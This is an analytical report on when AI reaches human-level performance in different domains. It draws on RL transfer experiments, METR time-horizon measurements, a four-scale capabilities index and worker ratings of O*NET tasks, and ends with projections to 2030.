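| Mathematics (MATH500) | +27.4 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Medicine (HEAD-QA) | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |

Most of the 54.7-point gain in planning probably reflects a low starting score, caused by how the study prompted the untrained model or how the model wrote its answers. Before training, the same Qwen model scored 10.7% in this study and 54.3% in the other. After training, the scores were nearly equal, at 65.4% and 66.1%. Gemma is also a weak test because it hardly improved at mathematics, so there was little gain to carry over. Scores in medicine barely changed in any of the three runs.

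Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest why the results are mixed. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used fewer different strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, though 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the untrained model's 16 attempts. In their mathematical account, training makes the strategies that worked in mathematics more common elsewhere, especially on questions the model represents similarly to mathematics questions. Performance in another subject would improve if those strategies work there, and decline if the subject needs strategies that have become rare.

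### Which subjects gain?

Cheng, Hao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time, then tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose substantially after training on other subjects. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables rose mainly after training on the same subject. The researchers think the first three subjects are common in pretraining data, so reinforcement learning brings out what the model already knows.

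Easy tests also gained more than hard ones. In a separate run, training only on the harder mathematics problems instead of all of them raised the score on a mathematics competition from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the score on a basic programming test from 82.3% to 73.1%. The smaller gains on hard tests are a problem for the claim that AI will reach human level in many domains at once, because professional standards are usually closer to the hard end.

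Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, with 5,000 problems per subject. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

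Training on logic problems about who is lying improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. This suggests a shared ability, though some of what carried over was probably just the habit of finishing with an answer in the expected form. On a science test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%, the model started at about 10%, which means it often failed to give a readable answer at all. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing.

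*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) suggests how large this effect can be. Training a small model with reinforcement learning to find counterexamples to mathematical statements raised its score on MATH-500 from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, where the model already formatted its answers correctly, its score rose from 83% to 88%. GSM8K is easier and left less room to improve, but the contrast is a reason to distrust very large gains from very low starting points.

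Formatting doesn't explain all of the gains. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen3-4B-Base model and found that only 1.8% of its results on MATH500 were misformatted answers. The model scored 71.6% before training, compared with about 40% at the start of the runs by Yang and colleagues. Training on mathematics raised its score to 79.8%, mostly by reducing reasoning errors. The same training also raised a programming score from 58.5% to 82.9%, though the training data contained almost no programming problems.

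Training on ordinary chat requests had nearly the same effect, raising mathematics to 79.2% and programming to 82.3%. The reward came from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and no one supplied correct answers. Training on mathematics also improved open-ended conversation, raising the score on the AlpacaEval test from 4.3% to 29.9%, but training on chat raised it much further, to 61.2%.

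The results for professional subjects are worse. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.2 points in others. A few extreme results strongly affect the average for other subjects, where three models lost more than 20 points and one gained 24. Still, only six of the 18 models improved in those subjects. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 points on tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

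Hu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one subject at a time. Training on mathematics or programming again lowered its scores on the professional tests. So did training on a broad mixture of knowledge questions, which suggests that these subjects have less in common with each other than mathematics has with programming.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of these experiments used small models and short questions. The run on Kimi K2.7 Code is much closer to what leading developers do, and scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. But all six consist mainly of programming or command-line work, and the 20-point gain came from solving five tasks out of 20 instead of one. Mehta and colleagues think the model learned better ways of finishing a job, such as meeting every requirement and checking its own work, more than new facts about programming.

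If so, the same habits should help in other kinds of work. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a model with 122 billion parameters trained on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and similar tools. None involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairing and extending real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The share of its attempts that included a formal test of the code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%.

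This is some of the best evidence that practice in one kind of work can improve performance in another. But it comes from a single run, and the model first imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the gain. Both studies are by Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in showing that its tasks teach general skills.

Other experiments with agents, models that act through a series of steps, have had mixed results. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training a model to predict how a computer's command line responds to each instruction also improved its predictions for software projects by 11.5 points, web search by 11.8 and other tools by 5. But in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training on BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut a model's score in a simulated online shop from 28.6 to 10.3, even though training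 on most of the other environments improved scores elsewhere.

These experiments don't settle what happens in frontier training. Results on Qwen models may not apply to other models. Cheng, Hao and colleagues note that even random or wrong rewards can improve Qwen's mathematics, but have much less effect on other model families. Leading developers also train on many subjects, and the order and mix of subjects can change the result. Yang and colleagues found that training on mathematics and then science gave a science score of 41%, while the reverse order gave 25%. Training on mathematics, science and logic together gave a science score of 40%, and a higher logic score than training on logic alone.

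The most useful experiment would train a large model on, say, 50 kinds of work, test it on a 51st, and compare its scores with human scores. If the model came close to professional level on the 51st without any practice, new professions would not need their own training tasks. We can't conclude that from a six-point gain on a programming test.

### Can developers turn any job into training tasks?

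If skills don't carry over well enough, each kind of work needs its own training tasks. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), host Dwarkesh Patel argued that a task is suitable for training only if the result can be checked and the model can repeat the task a huge number of times from the same starting point. Patel calls the second property being "grindable".

Patel gives the example of using a website. It is easy to check whether a parcel has been ordered, but a shop will block a program that goes through its checkout a thousand times at once, and copying every website takes a lot of labour. By contrast, a software project can be copied into hundreds of identical containers, so every attempt starts from the same state and any difference in the result must come from what the model did. Nobody can replay the founding of a company or a day of trading in this way. Patel called this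 a naive theory from someone outside the laboratories, but it explains why checkable work such as booking a flight could still lag behind mathematics.

Judging quality is a separate difficulty. Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, thinks models can tell a mediocre student essay from a good one, but not a good student essay from something people would choose to read. The large gain on AlpacaEval doesn't show whether he is right, because another language model judged the responses.

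This problem may have existed even within mathematics. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models at the time were much better at inequalities than at algebraic geometry, and guessed that data for inequalities was easier to generate. But he thought the biggest obstacle to good mathematical research, as to automating anything else, was that models couldn't work on one task for months. That is closer to Shah's view that one missing ability holds back many subjects.

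The reply to Patel is that developers can buy or build the tasks. For *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer-support company with over 2,500 records and other entities, 23 software tools and marking schemes written by experts. One pass through the training tasks raised a model's success rate on unseen tasks in the same company from 25% to 37%, and its scores on three outside benchmarks by 4.5 to 7.4 points. For the office tasks, programs check the files and other results the model produces. The team began with 430 of these tasks and discarded only 27, because they relied on restricted outside services or didn't run the same way each time, but its experts had set out to write tasks that a program could mark.

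Building training tasks for every profession would be expensive, but it could be done quickly. If a profession needs 1,000 tasks and each takes an expert a week to build, the work would take one person about 20 years, or a hundred people ten weeks. A company with enough money could do this for many professions at once, so AI could reach human level in them at about the same time even if skills hardly carry over from one to another. Which professions came first would depend largely on what developers chose to pay for.

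Money helps less when results take years to appear. Sanderson's example is an idea about the symmetries of equations that Joseph-Louis Lagrange began and Évariste Galois developed. Galois tried to publish it and was rejected, and mathematicians generally accepted it only about a century after Lagrange's first steps. Few jobs take that long to show results, but a developer who wants to reward good long-term investments or successful drug programmes can't wait for eight attempts at each one. The developer would need a simulation that accurately predicts the outcome, or a model that had learned enough from faster work to do without the practice.

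## Comparing domains with human performance

To find out when AI reaches human level in different domains, researchers need to give people and models the same tests in each one. Few studies have done this. The most useful ones either time people on each task or include human scores alongside the models' scores.

### Difficulty in human working time

METR introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A task's length is the time skilled people need to complete it, and models are tested on the same tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon may work for only ten minutes on a task that takes a person an hour.

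METR assumes that success falls along an S-curve as tasks get longer:

P(success) = σ(β log₂(h / t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software and research tasks, β is roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 12 minutes.

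In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other kinds of work, using published scores on nine existing benchmarks. Some of these have only one overall score per model. For those, METR assumed β was 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce the score. Suppose half the tasks on a benchmark take people 15 minutes, the other half take four hours, and a model scores 50%. Its horizon is one hour, because a model with that horizon should get 77% of the short tasks and 23% of the long ones.

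Many of the human times are rough. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 competition mathematics problems and got 24 right. For one set of programming puzzles, he assumed from his practice for job interviews that easy, medium and hard problems take 8, 20 and 40 minutes.

METR needed a different method for driving. It used data on how far Tesla's self-driving software goes before the driver takes over, and counted an hour without a takeover as success on an hour-long task. If drivers take over once an hour on average, the 50% horizon is 42 minutes.

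### A close cluster and two laggards

Science questions, competition mathematics and programming all had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. If horizons double every four months, the fourfold range from 50 to 200 minutes represents only eight months of progress.

Horizons for computer use (operating ordinary software and websites) were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain much of the gap. They were involved in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks. METR doubts that they fully explain the gap, since models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

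Tesla's software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

The time-horizon method didn't work for video understanding, because a video's length had too little effect on accuracy for a time horizon to mean much. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of half an hour to an hour.

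### Converting the gap into months

If two domains improve at the same rate, the lag between them is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings that separate them:

lag = D × log₂(h₁ / h₂)

A 40-fold gap is 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold gap is 6.6. The table shows the lag for computer use under four estimates of METR's doubling time.

| Doubling time | Horizon 40 times shorter | Horizon 100 times shorter |
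|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 37 months | 47 months |
| 4 months (2024, in the original study) | 21 months | 27 months |
| 3.6 months (newest figure) | 19 months | 24 months |
| 89 days (since 2024, in the January 2026 revision) | 16 months | 19 months |

METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. Improving by the same amount takes less than half as long at the fastest rate of improvement as at the slowest.

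The formula fails when domains improve at different rates. Suppose AI has a one-hour horizon in both software and driving, and the human standard in both is 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months in software and every 20 months in driving, AI reaches the human standard in software after 21 months and in driving after almost nine years.

The lag in time horizons also doesn't always match the lag in reaching human level, because different jobs need different horizons. Suppose a useful office assistant only needs to handle ten-minute tasks on a computer, while a useful software engineer needs to handle 40-hour projects, which are 240 times longer. Even with horizons 100 times shorter for computer use than for software engineering, AI would be ready for the office job about five months before the engineering job.

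Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In early 2025, the horizon for computer use was around two minutes. If the same pattern holds there, which nobody has shown, computer use could have closed much of the gap quickly.

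### METR's newer figures

METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and found that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

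By then the strongest models were succeeding at most of the tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. It also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. The people METR timed were new to each project, more like freelancers than experienced employees. The tasks also had clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't check.

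*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version of the task set in November, with much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The human completion times in the new set are mostly estimates too.

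In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much bad estimates matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That equals about four months of progress at the newest rate, which is small compared with a two-year lag. However, the doubling time could be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

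### Work that is hard to check

The judgment tasks suggest a larger spread than the software tasks. METR asked models to design new AI tests that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR has too few of these tasks to estimate a reliable trend.

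The recent acceleration may have widened this gap. Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up similarly.

Results from inside AI companies also suggest that AI's performance on ordinary work lags behind its performance on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data on tasks that employees at OpenAI and Google gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times longer than the horizon from OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than the one from Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that is a lag of 18 or 19 months.

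Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer. But Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than using direct measurements. Some of the employees' requests may also be impossible, and a person would fail at those too.

The lag looks shorter at a 50% success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours, which is 13 to 20 times shorter than a 40-hour working week. At the newest doubling time, the lag is 13 to 16 months. The comparison is crude because the models and tasks differ.

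Even within AI research, performance is very uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

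### People on the same scale as models

A September 2026 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index includes nine groups of human test-takers, ranging from average people to committees of experts. It has four scales instead of one because a single scale cannot place people above models on some tests and below them on others. Most people get nearly everything right on some visual puzzles and do little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many models do the opposite.

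Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and the expected score on a benchmark is

score = c + (1 − c) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where *c* is the score from guessing, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and each *a* is how much the benchmark depends on that ability. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most. One of the four, answering older question sets, is of little use here because recent models haven't taken those tests. The other three gave these results at the end of August 2026, with forecasts that assume the recent trend continues:

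| Ability | Skilled generalist | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Passed | Passed |
| Agentic work (long tasks with many steps) | About level | Models pass a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | About level | Models reach an expert by spring 2027 and pass the top performer by mid-2028 |

On the science scale, every model since 2023 scores above all the human groups. If experts are the standard, AI reached human level in science about four years before it is expected to on puzzles. However, the science benchmarks mostly test broad recall. People with PhDs in chemistry scored 43% on one chemistry test, against 81% for the best model, probably because few chemists know every specialised part of the subject. Passing that test is much easier than doing a chemist's research, so 2023 is too early a date for AI reaching human level in science as a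 profession.

The data are also sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker on average. Average people mostly took easy tests and experts mostly took hard ones, so there are few shared tests for comparing the two groups. To compensate, the researchers required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees to be at least as good as their members. They also assumed that new models in a family are usually better than the previous ones. Without both assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation gave different results for what the four abilities were.

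Even with them, four of the ten runs place the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, models are about to pass every human group at agentic work but are still worse than the average person at puzzles. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right. The order of the domains is more believable than the dates.

The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which isn't possible in many jobs. The researchers tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, but the calculation didn't converge. So the index can't represent jobs that AI can't do until its weakest relevant skill is good enough.

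*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares models with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, including mathematics, reading and writing, visual processing and memory, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A model could score 90% overall without being able to store such memories, and that gap could still hold it back in many professions at once, as in Shah's argument.

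### Mathematics, and everything else on the same date

Mathematics shows how quickly AI can cross the human range in one domain. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. By then the model had also helped solve long-standing open problems.

Tier 4 has no good human score, but this matters less than usual because AI passed every possible standard between 5% and 97% within those 14 months, leaving aside any effect of the revision. If mathematicians would score below 5% in the time allowed, AI passed them even earlier. For comparison, teams of exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, about 40 people, collectively solved 35% of a set of FrontierMath problems in four and a half hours with internet access.

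In the same month, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. People scored 72.4% on the original OSWorld, but its tasks were different, so the similar scores don't show that AI has reached human level at computer use. AI had solved nearly all of a very hard mathematics test but still failed more than a quarter of the computer tasks.

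Models have improved at puzzles faster than projected based on the four-scale index. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series as two of the benchmarks that define the index's puzzle scale. Models might still do worse on other puzzles, but the forecast that they would reach expert level in spring 2027 now looks too late.

AI has probably improved more slowly at driving than in any other domain METR measured. If the trends from early 2025 continued for the next 18 months, the time horizon for Tesla's software grew by a factor of 1.9, compared with 23 for programming and similar work.

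Epoch AI's subject indices show a smaller difference between mathematics and software. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Neither index is scaled to human performance, so the six-point difference doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra is closer to professional level in mathematics or in software.

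### How many years apart?

METR's fourfold range implies a spread of less than a year for intellectual tasks with checkable answers. Including computer use extends the spread to about two years. The human groups in the four-scale index suggest a gap of about four years between science questions and abstract puzzles, or somewhat less if 2023 is too early a date for science and 2027 too late for puzzles.

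METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a time horizon would take three years to grow by three orders of magnitude and four years to grow by four. So a reasonable estimate for work done on a computer is that AI reaches human level in the easier domains three to five years before the harder ones.

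If crossing points follow a bell curve, and five domains drawn at random from it are typically four years apart from first to last, the standard deviation is about 1.7 years. AI would then go from 20% of tasks to 99% in a little over five years, close to the result from Finnveden's benchmarks. The agreement only modestly supports these estimates, since both rely on a few tests that researchers chose because AI was likely to make progress on them.

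That choice of tests probably makes the spread look too small. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, mostly need skills that none of its benchmarks measure. Faster progress would bring the crossing points closer together in time only if it included those skills too, and most of the measured acceleration has been in programming and mathematics.

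## Worker ratings of thousands of occupational tasks

Researchers have less room to choose tasks that suit AI if they start from a list of everything people do at work. The US Department of Labor keeps such a list, O*NET, which divides hundreds of occupations, including management and nursing, into 18,786 tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used it in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, probably the broadest test so far of AI on ordinary work.

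GPT-4 first picked out 11,768 tasks on which it predicted a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote short scenarios for them that included all the necessary information. In one, a restaurant's till has broken, and a waiter has to write three bills for a table of five, with happy-hour discounts and two tax rates. In another, a hotel manager has to plan a weekend's shifts within 760 hours of labour.

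People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five models' answers to a scenario, without being told that AI had written the answers. The results cover 6,648 tasks, 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and 60,845 ratings.

The scale runs from 1 to 9. An answer scoring 3 or less needs substantial or complete rework, and one scoring 4 to 6 is useful after editing. A manager would accept an answer scoring 7 without edits, though it only just meets the requirements. An 8 matches the average worker, and a 9 is better. Overall, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. One answer that raters marked down charged two groups of diners $6 each for a plate of calamari that cost $6 in total.

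### A flat curve

The chance of a usable answer falls slowly as tasks get longer:

P(score of at least 7) = σ(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T)

Here σ is the same S-curve as before and *T* is the number of minutes the task takes a person. The slope of −0.27 is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A 60% chance of success is odds of 1.5 to 1, or log-odds of 0.41. Each tenfold increase in task length subtracts 0.27 from the log-odds, which lowers a 60% chance by six to seven percentage points.

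The table compares this curve with METR's curve for a model with a one-hour time horizon.

| Time the task takes a person | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, all models | 69% | 63% | 57% | 50% |
| METR, one model | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |

When success rates fall steeply with task length, as on METR's curve, a better model almost always succeeds at tasks of a certain length that its predecessor almost always failed, while success on much shorter and much longer tasks hardly changes. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. When the curve is flat, a better model raises success a little at every length, which they call a rising tide. In MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026), Mertens compares the rising tide to standing on a beach and seeing "the water rising around everyone, step by step".

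The contrast doesn't seem to come from pooling strong and weak models, which can flatten a curve. Mertens and colleagues also fitted each model separately, and with few exceptions the curves were not systematically steeper. When they fitted METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, which is less steep than the METR curve in the table but still four times as steep as their own. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed that slope. Random errors in the workers' time estimates could also flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

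They suspect the difference comes from the work itself. Many of METR's tasks have a definite solution, such as finding a particular bug, and one mistake can ruin a long piece of software. But a project report with one weak paragraph may still be good enough to send.

### A fast time horizon with slow gains

The leading models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the length of task they could do at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That is faster than the growth METR (2026) reported, in which time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its original study, or doubled every three and a half months.

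These numbers describe the same progress, though they look inconsistent. A doubling every 2.7 months is 4.4 doublings a year, or 1.34 tenfold steps. At a slope of −0.27, each tenfold step adds only 0.27 to the log-odds of success, so a year's progress adds 0.36. A task that starts at a 60% success rate, or log-odds of 0.41, reaches 0.77, or 68%. The leading models' slope is slightly steeper, at −0.31, and gives 69%.

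The same growth in time horizon would matter much more on a steeper curve:

| Slope per tenfold increase in length | −0.27 | −1.08 | −2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after one year, starting from 60% | 68% | 86% | 96% |

The last column is roughly METR's slope for a single model. So a fast-growing time horizon is good evidence that models are quickly becoming more reliable on METR's software tasks, but not on these office tasks.

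When the curve is flat, the time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. For the leading models in the third quarter of 2025, the fitted formula gives a horizon of nearly 70 hours at 60% success and about three minutes at 80%. Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which rose 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

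MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) announced an earlier version of the study and contrasted it with METR's evidence of rapid surges. "Overturns" is too strong. The study found a different curve from METR's, but it covered different work, so METR could still be right about software.

### Legal work and repair work

O*NET groups occupations into 22 job families, and the success rate ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. It was 56.0% in management and 64.9% among healthcare practitioners.

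The gap between the lowest family, legal work, and the highest, repair work, is 0.81 in log-odds. The leading models gained 0.41 a year, so legal work was about two years behind repair work. With effective compute growing by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, a two-year lag corresponds to two to three orders of magnitude of effective compute.

The ranking is weak evidence of which jobs AI will automate first. The study tested only the written side of repair work, such as explaining how to find a fault. Computer and mathematical work came near the bottom, at 55.6%, although programming is one of AI's strongest subjects. The tasks in that category were among the longest, averaging 20 hours, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without running programs or opening files.

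The slopes also differ between families. Personal care had the steepest, at −0.39, and half of the families had slopes not clearly different from zero. The curve for healthcare practitioners, based on over 5,000 ratings, looks nearly flat, but the estimate for legal work is based on only 600 and is too uncertain to rule out a slope as steep as the average.

### Larger models and newer models

Mertens and colleagues compared models with more than 100 billion parameters with smaller ones, and models from 2025 with those from 2023 and 2024. Their fitted curves imply these differences in success, in percentage points:

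| | 6-minute tasks | 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models compared with smaller ones | +10 | +5 |
| Newer models compared with older ones | +8 | +9 |

Larger models have the biggest advantage on short tasks, while newer models are better by about the same amount at every task length. This holds when the analysis accounts for size and release date together. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training, such as reinforcement learning, to learn how to combine shorter tasks into long ones.

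If that is right, the broad improvement did not come from larger pretraining runs alone. The comparison can't establish this, because newer models differ from older ones in data and algorithms as well as post-training. But newer models raised success by similar amounts in most job families, so the improvement, whatever its cause, was not confined to programming and mathematics.

### Broad and gradual, or broad and sudden?

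A "crashing wave" is a sudden gain in AI ability on a narrow set of tasks, while a "rising tide" is a gradual gain across many tasks. A fast takeoff would be both sudden and broad, so evidence against crashing waves is not necessarily evidence against a fast takeoff.

A flat curve can still move up quickly. If log-odds rose by 2 in a year instead of 0.41, tasks with a 60% success rate would reach 92%, tasks of every other length would improve too, and the slope would still be −0.27. The evidence against a sudden transition is therefore the measured pace of 8 to 10 percentage points a year. For the period from mid-2024 to late 2025, the data best match the "together and gradual" cell of the two-by-two table, but only loosely, because the job families are spread over two to three orders of magnitude of effective compute and the example in that cell allowed only one.

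If each task had a date on which AI began to do it acceptably, the pace of the fitted curve would also imply a wide spread in those dates, with a standard deviation of 4.4 years. The comparisons with human performance suggested about 1.7 years. Some of the extra spread probably comes from inconsistent ratings. If raters gave the wrong verdict on one answer in ten, a true rise from 62.5% to 75% would look like a rise from 60% to 70%, making progress appear slower than it is.

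As with benchmark averages, a gradual rise can hide sudden changes. If eight tasks in every hundred went from impossible to easy for AI each year, average success would rise by eight percentage points a year, but workers who do those eight tasks would have no gradual warning. Mertens and colleagues looked for waves among tasks of similar length and among tasks in the same job family, so they could have missed a wave among tasks that share something else, such as the need to remember earlier conversations.

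### What the ratings leave out

The screening removed 37% of O*NET tasks, mostly because a text model could do little to help with them. Mertens and colleagues say their results don't apply to all human work. The scenarios also left out anything that requires opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people, even though finding the relevant information is often much of the work in a real job.

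Nobody used the answers in a workplace, either. A rater can judge whether a hotel's shift plan looks right, but not whether the hotel would run smoothly with it. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, Hong found that none met the standard for employees. This suggests that employers who have to rely on the work may be stricter than raters, though Epoch's work is mostly research and harder than many of the tasks in O*NET.

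The raters also didn't score any human answers, so we can't tell how close a score of 49.7% is to human level. If a rating of 8 represents the quality of an average worker, many workers must sometimes fall short of it, and 49.7% at that standard might already be close to human level.

*Rising Tides*, a blog post by a layperson who used AI to help with the criticism, criticized the first version of the study. It called the methods mostly solid but doubted that "minimally sufficient" work is good enough to automate a job. If a lawyer has to check every brief to find the bad ones, much of the time saved disappears. The post also said that raters would probably guess they were judging AI, because they were recruited through Prolific, a site popular with AI developers, and that this could make them stricter or more lenient.

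The most serious objection in the post is that raters may judge long tasks more leniently. In one scenario rated as a week's work, the task is to design a nine-month training programme for future managers on a $150,000 budget. The models answered in a page or two. A rater might accept that as a sensible outline without believing it replaces a week of work. If this happened often, the curve would look flat because the long tasks were not really long. The calculation about time estimates being wrong by a factor of 5.5 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the errors are random.

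*Rising Tides* also objects that the screening prompt told GPT-4 to consider technology expected within the next 12 to 24 months. This objection matters less because the prompt only affected which tasks entered the study, and people then rated what the models wrote.

Open Philanthropy and an unnamed technology company paid for the research. The funding gives no obvious reason to expect a flat curve rather than a steep one, though a technology company may well want AI to look capable. The researchers discarded about 43% of the original data and collected replacements because of failed attention checks, implausible answers and similar problems.

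### The projection for 2030

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to produce minimally sufficient answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They project 85% to 96% for answers of average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for better-than-average answers. Near-perfect success at average quality might take until about 2035.

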